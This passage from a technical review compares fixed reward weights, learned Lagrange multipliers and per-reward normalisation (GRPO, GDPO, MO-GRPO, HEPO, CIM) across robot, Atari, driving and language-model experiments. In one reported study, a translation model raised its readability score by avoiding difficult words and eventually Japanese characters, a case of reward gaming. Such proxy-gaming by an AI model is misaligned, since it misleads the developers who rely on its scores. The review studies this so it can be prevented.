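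Zheng and colleagues tested CIM on five control tasks with very rare rewards, using five random seeds. In one task, an agent had to find a target with a radius of 10 centimetres in a maze 12 metres wide. In another, a simulated four-legged robot received a reward only after running 10 metres. PPO trained on the task reward alone failed all five tasks. CIM reached a mean success rate of 0.8 in the maze and 1.0 at balancing a pendulum upright.

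CIM also beat several other novelty methods, but this is weak evidence about constraints because its bonus was different too. Zheng and colleagues specified which kinds of novelty mattered, such as forward position and speed. For a simulated humanoid, this reduced the space to explore from 376 dimensions to two. They also compared the same bonus with and without the learned multiplier, which is a better test of the constraint. Without the multiplier, the agent did worse and was more easily distracted by novelty after first reaching the target.

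They also added the multiplier to other bonuses. It improved the results of the MADE bonus by nearly half, but it did not help ICM on the four-legged robot, where the agent explored poorly even when the bonus covered only the relevant directions. Requiring a minimum level of task performance can limit how much a bonus distracts the agent, but it does not help if the bonus never leads the agent to the task reward.

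CIM's results changed little when Zheng and colleagues varied k and the multiplier's step size over a wide range. This is stronger evidence of low sensitivity than good results at a single setting, but it covers only simulated control tasks with rare rewards.

### HEPO: heuristic rewards for robots

Chen and colleagues suggested in 2022 that EIPO might also work for hand-written rewards. Lee, Hong and Agrawal, from the same research group, tested this in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) and found that EIPO needed a different floor. They studied heuristic rewards, which give a robot frequent feedback about behaviour its designer expects to help. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the task reward measures progress towards a destination. The heuristic reward also includes terms for staying upright and facing the right way, and penalties for effort,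 energy use and pushing joints to their limits.

Their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), solves

maximise T(π) + X(π) subject to T(π) ≥ T(π_H)

where π_H is a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. The multiplier works as in EIPO and starts at zero, so training begins with the plain sum of the two rewards. Each policy makes half of the attempts in every round, and both learn from all of them. Single estimates of the gap between the policies proved unstable, so HEPO updates the multiplier using the median of the last eight.

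EIPO's floor makes sense when an agent can learn something from the task reward alone. Many of the robot tasks give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. A policy trained only on that reward often learns little, so a floor set at its performance provides hardly any protection. When Lee and colleagues used the task-only policy in HEPO's constraint on tasks such as Ant, performance dropped, sometimes below that of the heuristic policy.

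The main experiment covered 29 simulated tasks, nine from the Isaac Gym benchmark and twenty in which two robotic hands manipulate objects, with five seeds per method. Lee and colleagues measured only task reward. HEPO beat the heuristic policy in 62% of comparisons, and the confidence interval lay above 50%. A fixed sum with a weight of 1 did slightly worse than the heuristic reward alone. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone but did not beat the heuristic policy.

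These results confirmed Chen and colleagues' finding that one fixed weight does not suit a wide range of tasks. Lee and colleagues chose a weight of 1 because it worked best on three tasks, then used it on all 29 without tuning it for each one. A designer who tuned the weight for each task might get better results from a fixed sum than they did. On the three tasks where they varied the weight, the fixed sum was always sensitive to it, while HEPO performed well across a wide range of weights.

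In Lee and colleagues' experiments, potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, did no better than training on the task reward alone. This supports the distinction between preserving the best policy and helping an algorithm find it. But the experiments are a weak test of shaping in general, because they used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, and its designers wrote it as a reward for each step, not as an estimate of future success.

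Lee and colleagues also tested HEPO on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with RND as the heuristic reward. HEPO scored higher than EIPO and matched an earlier RND agent while using one fifth of that agent's 2 billion training frames. The result is encouraging but covers only one game, and HEPO has had no test as wide as Chen and colleagues' over 61 games.

### Reward functions written by students

Experts tune benchmark rewards heavily, so these rewards may make the designer's job look easier than it is. Lee and colleagues therefore asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, to write a heuristic reward for a robot arm opening a cabinet. The students had a short time to write a reward, train a policy, watch videos of the result and revise. One group trained with HEPO and the other with PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one algorithm.

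Lee and colleagues then trained HEPO and PPO on all twelve finished rewards, with PPO using the heuristic reward alone. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the expert-written reward scored 1. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO scored 0.44. HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve rewards.

The students made ordinary mistakes. One gave the penalty for large actions a weight of 1, while the expert version used 7.5. Two gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

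The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because HEPO received the task reward and PPO did not. Lee and colleagues report no results for a fixed sum of task and heuristic rewards in these twelve cases, and some of HEPO's advantage may come simply from including the task reward. Including it was not always enough, since potential-based shaping and a method that phases out the heuristic during training both used the task reward and scored 0.00.

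HEPO also remained dependent on the heuristic. Across the twelve rewards, its score had a correlation of 0.9 with the heuristic policy's score. Such a link is likely because the floor is set at the heuristic policy's level. If a reward with the wrong sign trains π_H to move away from the cabinet, T(π_H) is close to zero and almost any policy satisfies the constraint. The multiplier is then unlikely to rise much, and the faulty heuristic keeps its full weight. The floor prevents HEPO from doing worse than the heuristic policy, but its success rate can still be low.

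### Several requirements at once

Tuning weights becomes much harder when there are several auxiliary rewards. The Ant reward has six coefficients, for staying upright, direction, effort, energy, joint limits and falling over. Trying every combination of five values for each would take 5⁶ = 15,625 training runs, or 78,125 with five seeds per combination. A more efficient search needs fewer runs, but the best value of one coefficient may still depend on the others.

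*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed using constraints to avoid this search. It divides an engineer's work into four steps: describing the desired behaviour, writing a reward whose best policy produces it, training the agent, and checking what the agent does. If the check fails, the engineer has to revise the reward and train again. Most published research deals with training, although the other steps may take much of an engineer's time.

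One study stated each behavioural requirement as a separate constraint and used Lagrange multipliers to find the weights. It tested this method on continuous control of video-game characters in two environments, Arena and OpenWorld. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that reprints the study, notes that researchers had used constrained reinforcement learning almost exclusively for safety. In a game, a constraint can instead describe how a character should behave, even if breaking it harms nobody.

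A designer with six requirements still has to choose six thresholds, but can often set each one, such as an upper limit on energy use, without trying every combination. However, thresholds that are reasonable individually can be impossible to satisfy together.

HEPO uses one multiplier for the whole heuristic reward, so it doesn't solve this problem. It can reduce the influence of all six Ant terms relative to the task, but the designer still sets the balance between energy use and staying upright. Replacing the coefficients that set this balance would require several thresholds or a ranking of the terms.

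### Weights that vary from state to state

EIPO, CIM and HEPO each use one multiplier for every situation at a given point in training. Nguyen and Nguyen tried a finer adjustment in 2026, without a constraint. In their method, ACWI, the reward in state s is

task reward + 0.001 · β(s) · novelty bonus

where a small neural network chooses β(s) between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus and the task reward that the agent goes on to collect. Searching for a key in a new room might therefore earn a large bonus if such searches tend to precede success, while equally novel but useless behaviour would earn less.

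Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI with ICM bonuses on five tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, using five seeds. They compared it with fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, and with an agent that received no bonus. On the four tasks that involved doors, keys or both, ACWI learned faster at first and varied less between seeds. A well-chosen fixed coefficient could still be competitive on a particular task, and they describe the benefit mainly as faster and steadier learning, not a higher final score.

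In two of the door tasks, the learned coefficients had fallen close to their minimum of 0.1 by the end of training. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw in most Atari games, where novelty mattered less once the agent could earn task reward reliably. On the fifth task, an empty room of 16 by 16 squares, ACWI had no clear advantage. The agent almost never reached the goal at first, so the bonus had no task reward to correlate with, and β stayed near its starting value.

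The constrained methods have the same limitation. If both of EIPO's policies earn zero task reward, the gap between them is zero and the multiplier doesn't change. CIM's floor stays at zero until the first success. Adaptive weighting can therefore reduce a bonus that has become harmful, but the initial weight still determines how the agent explores before it finds any task reward. ACWI also has no floor under the task reward, so β could stay large in states where the bonus accompanies success without helping to cause it.

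### Limits of the simulator evidence

Repeated trials are the main strength of these experiments. A researcher can run dozens of weights over several games and measure the score exactly, which would take a lot of compute with a large language model. These sweeps are the best evidence in this literature that a fixed weight tuned on one task can fail on another, since only the weight changes within each game. Five seeds are enough to detect the large losses in *Elevator Action*, but small differences, such as EIPO's shortfall in *Crazy Climber*, need more runs.

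The choice of auxiliary rewards limits how far these results apply. EIPO and CIM can reduce a novelty bonus almost to zero at the end of training without harm, but a designer who wants brevity needs a brevity reward to keep its influence. Chen et al. and Lee et al. judged their methods by task reward and did not measure how much auxiliary reward remained.

An untrained Atari agent has no skill to lose, and the main danger is that a bonus will keep it from discovering the task reward. A pretrained language model can already solve some problems, and an auxiliary reward may destroy that ability. Its developer can measure the ability before training and use the result to set a minimum for task performance. This was not possible for the control tasks on which PPO alone learned nothing.

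EIPO and HEPO are also hard to transfer because each trains two policies. Sharing attempts between the policies avoids doubling the number of games played, but the computer still has to store and update both. Lee and colleagues warn that the extra memory may hinder the use of HEPO for language models, and suggest a single-policy version as future work. A floor based on a measured success rate would remove the need for a second policy, but the developer would have to decide when to raise the floor.

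## How reward normalisation changes the weight a designer sets

Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually add them up and pass the total to GRPO (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *GDPO*). GRPO then rescales the total separately for each prompt. An auxiliary reward can therefore have much more or much less influence than its weight suggests, and its influence can differ between prompts in the same batch.

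### Adding first and normalising afterwards

With two rewards, GRPO compares the responses to a prompt by their total reward S, which is the task reward plus w times the auxiliary reward. The advantage of a response is

A = (S − mean of S) / σ_S

where σ_S is the sample standard deviation of S in the group. In the earlier example of two correct responses out of eight, with no auxiliary reward, each correct response gets 0.75/0.46 = 1.62 and each wrong one gets −0.54.

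To separate the two rewards, let σ_T and σ_X be the standard deviations of the task and auxiliary rewards in the group. Let z_T and z_X be the two rewards after subtracting the mean of each and dividing by its own standard deviation. The same advantage is then

A = (σ_T / σ_S) · z_T + (w · σ_X / σ_S) · z_X

The auxiliary reward's effective weight relative to the task reward is w · σ_X / σ_T, where σ_X and σ_T are the standard deviations of the auxiliary and task rewards within a group. Suppose w is 0.2 and the auxiliary reward is a length score with a standard deviation of 0.3. If four of eight responses are correct, σ_T is 0.53 and the effective weight is 0.11. If only one is correct, σ_T is 0.35 and the effective weight is 0.17.

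If all eight answers are correct, σ_T is zero and only the length scores differ. The weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels. A weight of 0.001 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that some implementations add to the denominator. The same happens if all eight answers are wrong and there is no gate.

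Dividing by σ_S keeps the responses within a group in the same order, so with a weight of 0.2 and length scores between 0 and 1, a correct response still ranks above every wrong one. But the weight no longer controls how strongly brevity affects the policy across the batch, because groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong produce advantages as large as any other group's.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on the update.

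### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues and Liu and colleagues propose the same change, which is to standardise each reward within the group before adding:

A = z_T + w · z_X

Liu and colleagues' version, GDPO, then standardises the sums over the whole batch, because some training runs failed to converge without this step. MO-GRPO omits it and adds the rewards with equal weights.

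After normalisation, multiplying a reward by 10 has no effect. If K uncorrelated rewards have equal weights, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three. Each additional reward at full weight therefore lowers the task reward's correlation with the advantage.

Liu and colleagues' coding experiments may show this dilution. When they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rate fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points on all four test sets, but GRPO's rose on three of the four.

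Liu and colleagues' main argument for GDPO is that GRPO discards information. Suppose two responses each receive two yes-or-no rewards. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the second response satisfies both requirements. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. Neither method gives the task priority. With equal weights, if one response is correct but too long and the other is wrong but short, both methods give both responses an advantage of zero.

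The two methods also define the weight w differently. When GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, one point of auxiliary reward is worth w points of task reward in every group. With separate normalisation, one standard deviation of auxiliary reward is worth w standard deviations of task reward. One point of auxiliary reward is then worth w · σ_T / σ_X points of task reward, and this value changes from group to group.

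### Experiments with separate normalisation

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a choice among 50 options. Each option had a hidden value, and three rewards measured it with noise whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also included a term that opposed the first. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The setting suits MO-GRPO because the reward with the largest spread was also the noisiest. A large spread can also come from real differences that the designer cares about, and normalising each reward separately scales these down too.

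In experiments closer to practice, Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more within a group than accuracy scores did. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It did this by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped using Japanese characters at all. A separate language model rated its translations above the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly and this figure was 68.8%.

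MO-GRPO had the highest preference rate in all five combinations of model and target language, but that rate is only weakly related to its two rewards. For Qwen2.5-3B, neither score changed by more than 0.01, yet the judge preferred the trained model's Japanese translations 88.8% of the time. Some of the improvement must come from qualities that the two scores do not measure.

Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version kept the rewards on their original scales and reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its responses had the correct format. Without the division, the declared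 weight means the same thing in every group, but a reward with a small range can have too little influence for the model to learn it.

On maths problems, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO again did better than GRPO overall, but both methods lowered DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on the hardest test, the 2024 AIME competition problems. This open reasoning model solved 55.4% of them before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, both methods reached nearly the full length score within about 100 training steps while correctness dropped. GDPO later recovered more of the loss, while GRPO's correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

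### Tiny differences count in full

Normalising each reward separately stops a reward with a large spread from dominating, but it also enlarges very small differences. Leng and colleagues give an example that uses GDPO, groups of eight and a weight of 1 on each reward.

In the first group, all eight responses are correct, and one has an auxiliary score 0.01 lower than the others'. That score is 0.00875 below the group mean, and the standard deviation is 0.01/√8, or about 0.0035, so the standardised score is −7/√8, or about −2.47. The task reward adds nothing because all the responses are correct. The size of the difference cancels, so the result would be the same if the score were lower by 0.5.

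In the second group, four responses are correct with full auxiliary scores, and four are wrong, so a gate sets their auxiliary scores to zero. Each wrong response gets −0.94 from each reward, or about −1.87 in total. A correct response with a trivial auxiliary shortfall in the first group is thus penalised more than a wrong response in the second. GDPO's batch step preserves this order because it rescales all the sums in the same way.

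Adding the rewards before normalising them, as GRPO does, has the same problem. GRPO also gives −2.47 to the correct response in the first group, at any positive weight, and only −0.94 to each wrong response in the second. Lowering the weight does help with GDPO, which in this pair of groups penalises the wrong responses more than the correct one once the weight is below about 0.61.

In groups with both correct and wrong responses, however, normalising the rewards separately can cause a priority inversion that GRPO would avoid. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, there is no gate, and all the auxiliary scores are equal except that one correct response scores 0.01 less. At a weight of 1, that response gets 0.94 − 2.47 = −1.54 under GDPO, while each wrong response gets −0.94 + 0.35 = −0.58, so the correct response ranks below all the wrong ones. Under GRPO, the 0.01 difference is negligible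 next to the full point for a correct answer.

For a task reward of 0 or 1, a small enough auxiliary weight rules out such reversals within a group. Two correctness scores that differ are at least about 2 standard deviations apart, and two auxiliary scores in a group of G responses are at most about √(2G) standard deviations apart. Any weight below √(2/G) is therefore safe, which means below 0.50 for groups of eight and below 0.35 for groups of 16. A graded task reward has no such threshold, because two responses' task scores can differ very slightly. This fits Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that a smaller weight makes reversals rarer but cannot rule them out.

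Near the end of one of Leng and colleagues' GDPO runs, 16% of the maths groups that entered the update were like the first group, with all eight responses correct. Their remedy, CONCUR, by default removes differences in auxiliary reward among responses that have the maximum task reward.

### Multipliers under a shared denominator

A constrained method changes its weights throughout training, so it needs each change to have a predictable effect. Girgis and colleagues analysed what happens when a Lagrange multiplier enters the total reward before GRPO normalises it. If reward k has multiplier λ_k and standard deviation σ_k in the group, its effective weight is

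λ_k · σ_k / σ_S

The denominator σ_S is the standard deviation of the total, so it depends on all the multipliers and on how the rewards vary together. Girgis and colleagues' theorem gives the rate at which the policy update changes when one multiplier changes. This rate includes a term for the reward being multiplied and further terms for the change in σ_S, which affects every reward.

Suppose the task reward and a cost are uncorrelated in one group and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. At a multiplier of 1 on the cost, the combined reward has a standard deviation σ_S of 0.71, so the task's effective weight is 0.5/0.71 = 0.71. At a multiplier of 3, σ_S is 1.58 and the task's effective weight falls to 0.32. In another group, where every response has the same cost, the task's effective weight is 1 at both multipliers.

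The ratio between the other rewards stays the same within a group, because they share a denominator, but it can change over a whole batch. A reward that varies mostly in groups of the second kind gains influence relative to one that varies mostly in groups of the first kind, even though both multipliers stay the same.

Standardising each reward separately removes the shared denominator. Some competition remains in Girgis and colleagues' method because the multipliers are scaled to sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. They also acknowledge that the resulting update does not exactly follow the original Lagrangian, so convergence proofs for the standard method do not carry over automatically. One departure is that a rare violation still counts for more than a common one. A response that breaks a rule gets −2.47 times the multiplier if it is the only one in eight to do so, compared with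 −0.94 times if four do.

Girgis and colleagues compared the two methods in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while keeping its battery charged and avoiding lava, with a 1% limit on each type of violation. When they added the rewards before normalising them, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier than the multipliers, and after about 150,000 training steps the order of influence of the lava penalty and the goal reward reversed. With separate normalisation, the multipliers let the violation rates rise towards the limit, and results varied less across five random seeds.

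The designer had asked for the best task performance within a 1% limit on violations, though some designers might prefer fewer. A designer could not tell from the small multipliers that the update was penalising violations more heavily than the limit required. Separate normalisation also gave better task results in the same team's driving and maths tests.

### Lowering the length weight

Liu and colleagues tested whether a designer can relax a length limit by lowering its weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They repeated the sweep with a gated length reward, which gave a point for staying within 4,000 tokens only if the answer was also correct. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of responses over the limit. Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of responses were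 over the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO, no gate | GDPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight had almost no effect on length. The share of overlong responses clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, and it was still below 5%. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to stay within the limit first at any of these weights, because that is much easier than solving the problem.

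Normalisation probably contributes too. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and only one response, a correct one, is over the limit. Under GDPO, its correctness score is 0.97 and its length score is −3.75. Unless the length weight is below 0.26, the total is negative and the update discourages this correct response. Overlong responses become rarer during training, so the standardised penalty for each one grows and offsets a lower declared weight.

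With the gate, the eight wrong responses get no length reward either, so the overlong correct response is no longer an outlier and its length score is only −0.85. The response's total is 0.11 at a weight of 1 and 0.75 at a weight of 0.25. The update encourages the response at every weight in the sweep, and more strongly as the weight falls.

With GDPO, the gate raised accuracy more than any change of weight did without it. At a weight of 1, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, whereas lowering the weight without the gate raised it to 54.7% at most. With GRPO, accuracy was 53.3% both with the gate at a weight of 1 and without it at a weight of 0.25. AIME has only 30 problems, with 16 responses to each, so one percentage point is about five responses, and gaps of a point or two may be chance. GDPO's average over five maths tests at a weight of 1 was also higher with the gate,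 at 70.4% compared with 68.8%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the weight is a more reliable control with the gate in place. This is clearest for GRPO, where each reduction in the weight led to more overlong responses and higher AIME accuracy. With GDPO, nearly all the change in length on AIME came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and the next two reductions added less than one percentage point. A designer who wanted 20% of responses over the limit would have to search between those two weights.

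Leng and colleagues' results are less favourable to the weight, even though their auxiliary rewards were gated. They used GDPO to train three models on maths, programming, instruction following and writing, with auxiliary weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table gives average scores on the maths and writing tests.

| Model | Tests | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 41.3 | 43.3 | 49.2 |
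| Qwen3-4B | Writing | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 46.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Writing | 66.2 | 65.9 | 61.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths | 50.2 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Writing | 58.6 | 59.4 | 49.9 |

Halving the weight on the auxiliary rewards recovered only 9% to 28% of the maths score that removing them recovered. When every response in a group is correct, the length reward alone still ranks them at any positive weight. Removing the auxiliary rewards lowered writing scores by 4.6 to 8.7 points, partly because the writing tests measure some of what those rewards encourage. Maths scores were highest at a weight of zero but writing scores were not, so a single weight for all tasks was a poor control.

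Leng and colleagues also trained with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Maths scores were between 0.7 points lower and 2.4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, but stayed more than six points below those of the models trained without auxiliary rewards. The division can't be the whole cause of the lower scores, because without it the length reward still favours some correct answers over others.

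The weight best controls the balance between the task and auxiliary rewards when the auxiliary reward is gated and most groups contain both correct and wrong responses, because the task reward then varies within those groups. As the model improves and more groups become entirely correct, the same weight gives the auxiliary reward more influence. A developer can detect this during training by recording the standard deviation of each reward and the share of groups in which every response has the same task reward.

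## Language-model experiments that compare constraints with fixed weights

Separate normalisation makes the effect of a weight more predictable, but the designer still has to choose the weight. With a learned multiplier, the designer chooses a threshold instead. Since 2023 several research groups have trained language models with fixed weights and with learned multipliers on the same data, and the constrained models have usually done better. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because most groups tried only one or two sets of fixed weights.

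### Two studies from 2023

The earliest of these experiments used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. These scores only approximate human judgement, so beyond a certain point responses can get worse as their scores rise.

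Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this problem with two automatic scores in place of reward models. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the intent matched, for example whether both replies were questions. They judged the results by an average of several other measures of quality and diversity. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point.

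A fixed weight cannot hold a reward at its proxy point, the value beyond which increasing the reward is no longer useful. Longer training pushes both rewards past their proxy points, so the best weight depends on the length of the run. Stopping early doesn't solve this, because the two rewards may pass their proxy points at different times.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used the proxy points as thresholds. One version keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring each reward to reach at least its threshold. The multiplier on a reward can fall to zero once that reward is high enough, but the reward may still rise as the model improves on the other reward. Another version requires each reward to equal its threshold, so a multiplier can become negative and push the reward back down.

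Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints improved the evaluation score. However, the constrained models benefited from extra information, because the researchers set the thresholds using evaluation scores measured during earlier training runs. A designer could use the same measurements to tune a fixed weight. A second method searches for the thresholds within a single run, but it still needs access to the evaluation score. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the approach to a learned reward model, it also had to train models without the constraint first to locate the proxy point.

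Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, ran something closer to an ordinary weight sweep. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The fixed-weight versions used the reward

helpfulness − ν · harm

with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The constrained version maximised helpfulness while a learned multiplier kept average harm below a limit. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B.

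The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the constrained model still did better than either weight. This is good evidence that a learned multiplier can replace a coarse search over fixed weights, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would do as well, because Dai and colleagues tested nothing between 2 and 5. Unless several policies tie at the multiplier's final value, training with that value as a fixed weight should reach a similar optimum. The constrained model may also have benefited from changes in the multiplier during training, which no fixed weight can reproduce.

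In practice, the threshold was also easier to interpret than a weight. Learned reward models have arbitrary units, so a weight of 1 has no fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on safety labels as well as comparisons, so that a positive cost indicates a harmful response and a negative cost a harmless one. Zero is therefore a natural reference point for the limit.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop doesn't measure the effect of the constraint alone, because each round also added new preference data and, from the second round on, prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

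A limit on average harm still permits some very harmful responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that address this. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead proposes a fixed penalty for violating the constraint.

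### Driving under safety rules

Girgis and colleagues compared fixed weights with constraints on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark in which a model plans the next four seconds of a car's path. The benchmark's score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress along the route, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and Stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts in a poor position and must correct its course.

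The researchers first trained a model with 3 billion parameters on human driving, then used reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes. The constrained versions maximised the weighted average while requiring 99% compliance with the rules on collisions, drivable area and direction. The fixed-weight versions added these four terms together, using one of two sets of weights. One set gave each term 0.25. The other, based on the model's weaknesses before reinforcement learning, gave 0.8 to the drivable area, 0.1 to collisions, and 0.05 each to direction and the weighted average. The last two columns of the table refer to Stage 1.

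| Training method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Drivable-area compliance | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Equal weights, summed first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| Equal weights, normalised separately | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.661 | 0.954 |
| Informed weights, summed first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Informed weights, normalised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
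| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Constrained, summed first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

All four fixed-weight models scored lower than the model had before reinforcement learning. They made more progress along the route but left the drivable area more often.

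With the informed weights and rewards summed first, the model became worse on the test scenes even by the reward it had trained on, so the formula probably didn't cause the decline. Drivable-area compliance fell by 0.146, which at a weight of 0.8 lowers the weighted sum by 0.117. The driving-quality terms have a weight of only 0.05, so they could have raised the sum by at most 0.05.

Normalisation is a likely cause. When all 16 sampled paths in a scene obey the rules, the weight of 0.05 cancels and the update favours faster progress at full strength. Separate normalisation keeps the weight at 0.05 in such scenes, and compliance with it was 0.765 instead of 0.643.

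The constrained runs followed a similar pattern. When Girgis and colleagues summed the rewards before normalising them, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum and the weight on driving quality approached zero, yet progress kept rising and compliance never reached 99% in training. When they normalised the rewards separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At around 2,500 steps the car began to cause more collisions, and the collision multiplier replaced the drivable-area multiplier as the dominant one, a change in priorities that fixed weights could not have made.

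The constraint seems to account for more of the Stage 1 gain than normalisation does. Replacing the informed weights with constraints raised the score from 0.623 to 0.774 when both methods used separate normalisation. Within the constrained method, separate normalisation raised the score only from 0.743 to 0.774. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, so the advantage of constraints over weights could shrink if better weights exist.

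Using the benchmark score itself as the reward also did worse than using constraints. Any violation reduces the score to zero, so if every sampled path in a scene breaks some rule, all of them earn zero and the model learns nothing from that scene. The constrained version can still distinguish a path that breaks one rule from one that breaks two.

As safety improved, route progress fell from 0.836 before reinforcement learning to 0.796 with the best constrained version in Stage 1, and from 0.878 to 0.863 in Stage 2. Progress makes up 5/16 of the weighted average, so the Stage 1 drop lowers that average by only about 0.01, while drivable-area compliance rose by 0.139. But a designer who regarded reaching the destination as the task would conclude that the auxiliary rewards reduced task success, and would also need to set a minimum for progress.

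PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the same constraints with PPO, had the best Stage 2 score, at 0.536 compared with 0.516, but the lowest progress in both stages. So the constraints also helped with an algorithm other than GRPO, although PPO needs a second network of similar size to predict returns. None of the methods reached 99% drivable-area compliance in these test scenes.

Girgis and colleagues ran a finer sweep of fixed weights in their small grid world, trying nine weights on the lava penalty, from 0 to 1, with the battery penalty's weight at either 0 or 0.1. When the rewards were summed before normalisation, even a lava weight of 0.01 reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum. With separate normalisation, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached its goal more often. A designer could use such a sweep to find a weight that gives roughly the desired rate of violations.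 The driving experiments had no comparable sweep.

### Short answers to school maths problems

In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the objective and task accuracy a constraint. They required a minimum rate of correct answers, and 99% compliance on format and on giving a whole number as the answer. The main baseline was GDPO, the fixed-weight method that normalises each reward separately. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

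| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| Constrained, summed first | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Constrained, normalised separately | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |

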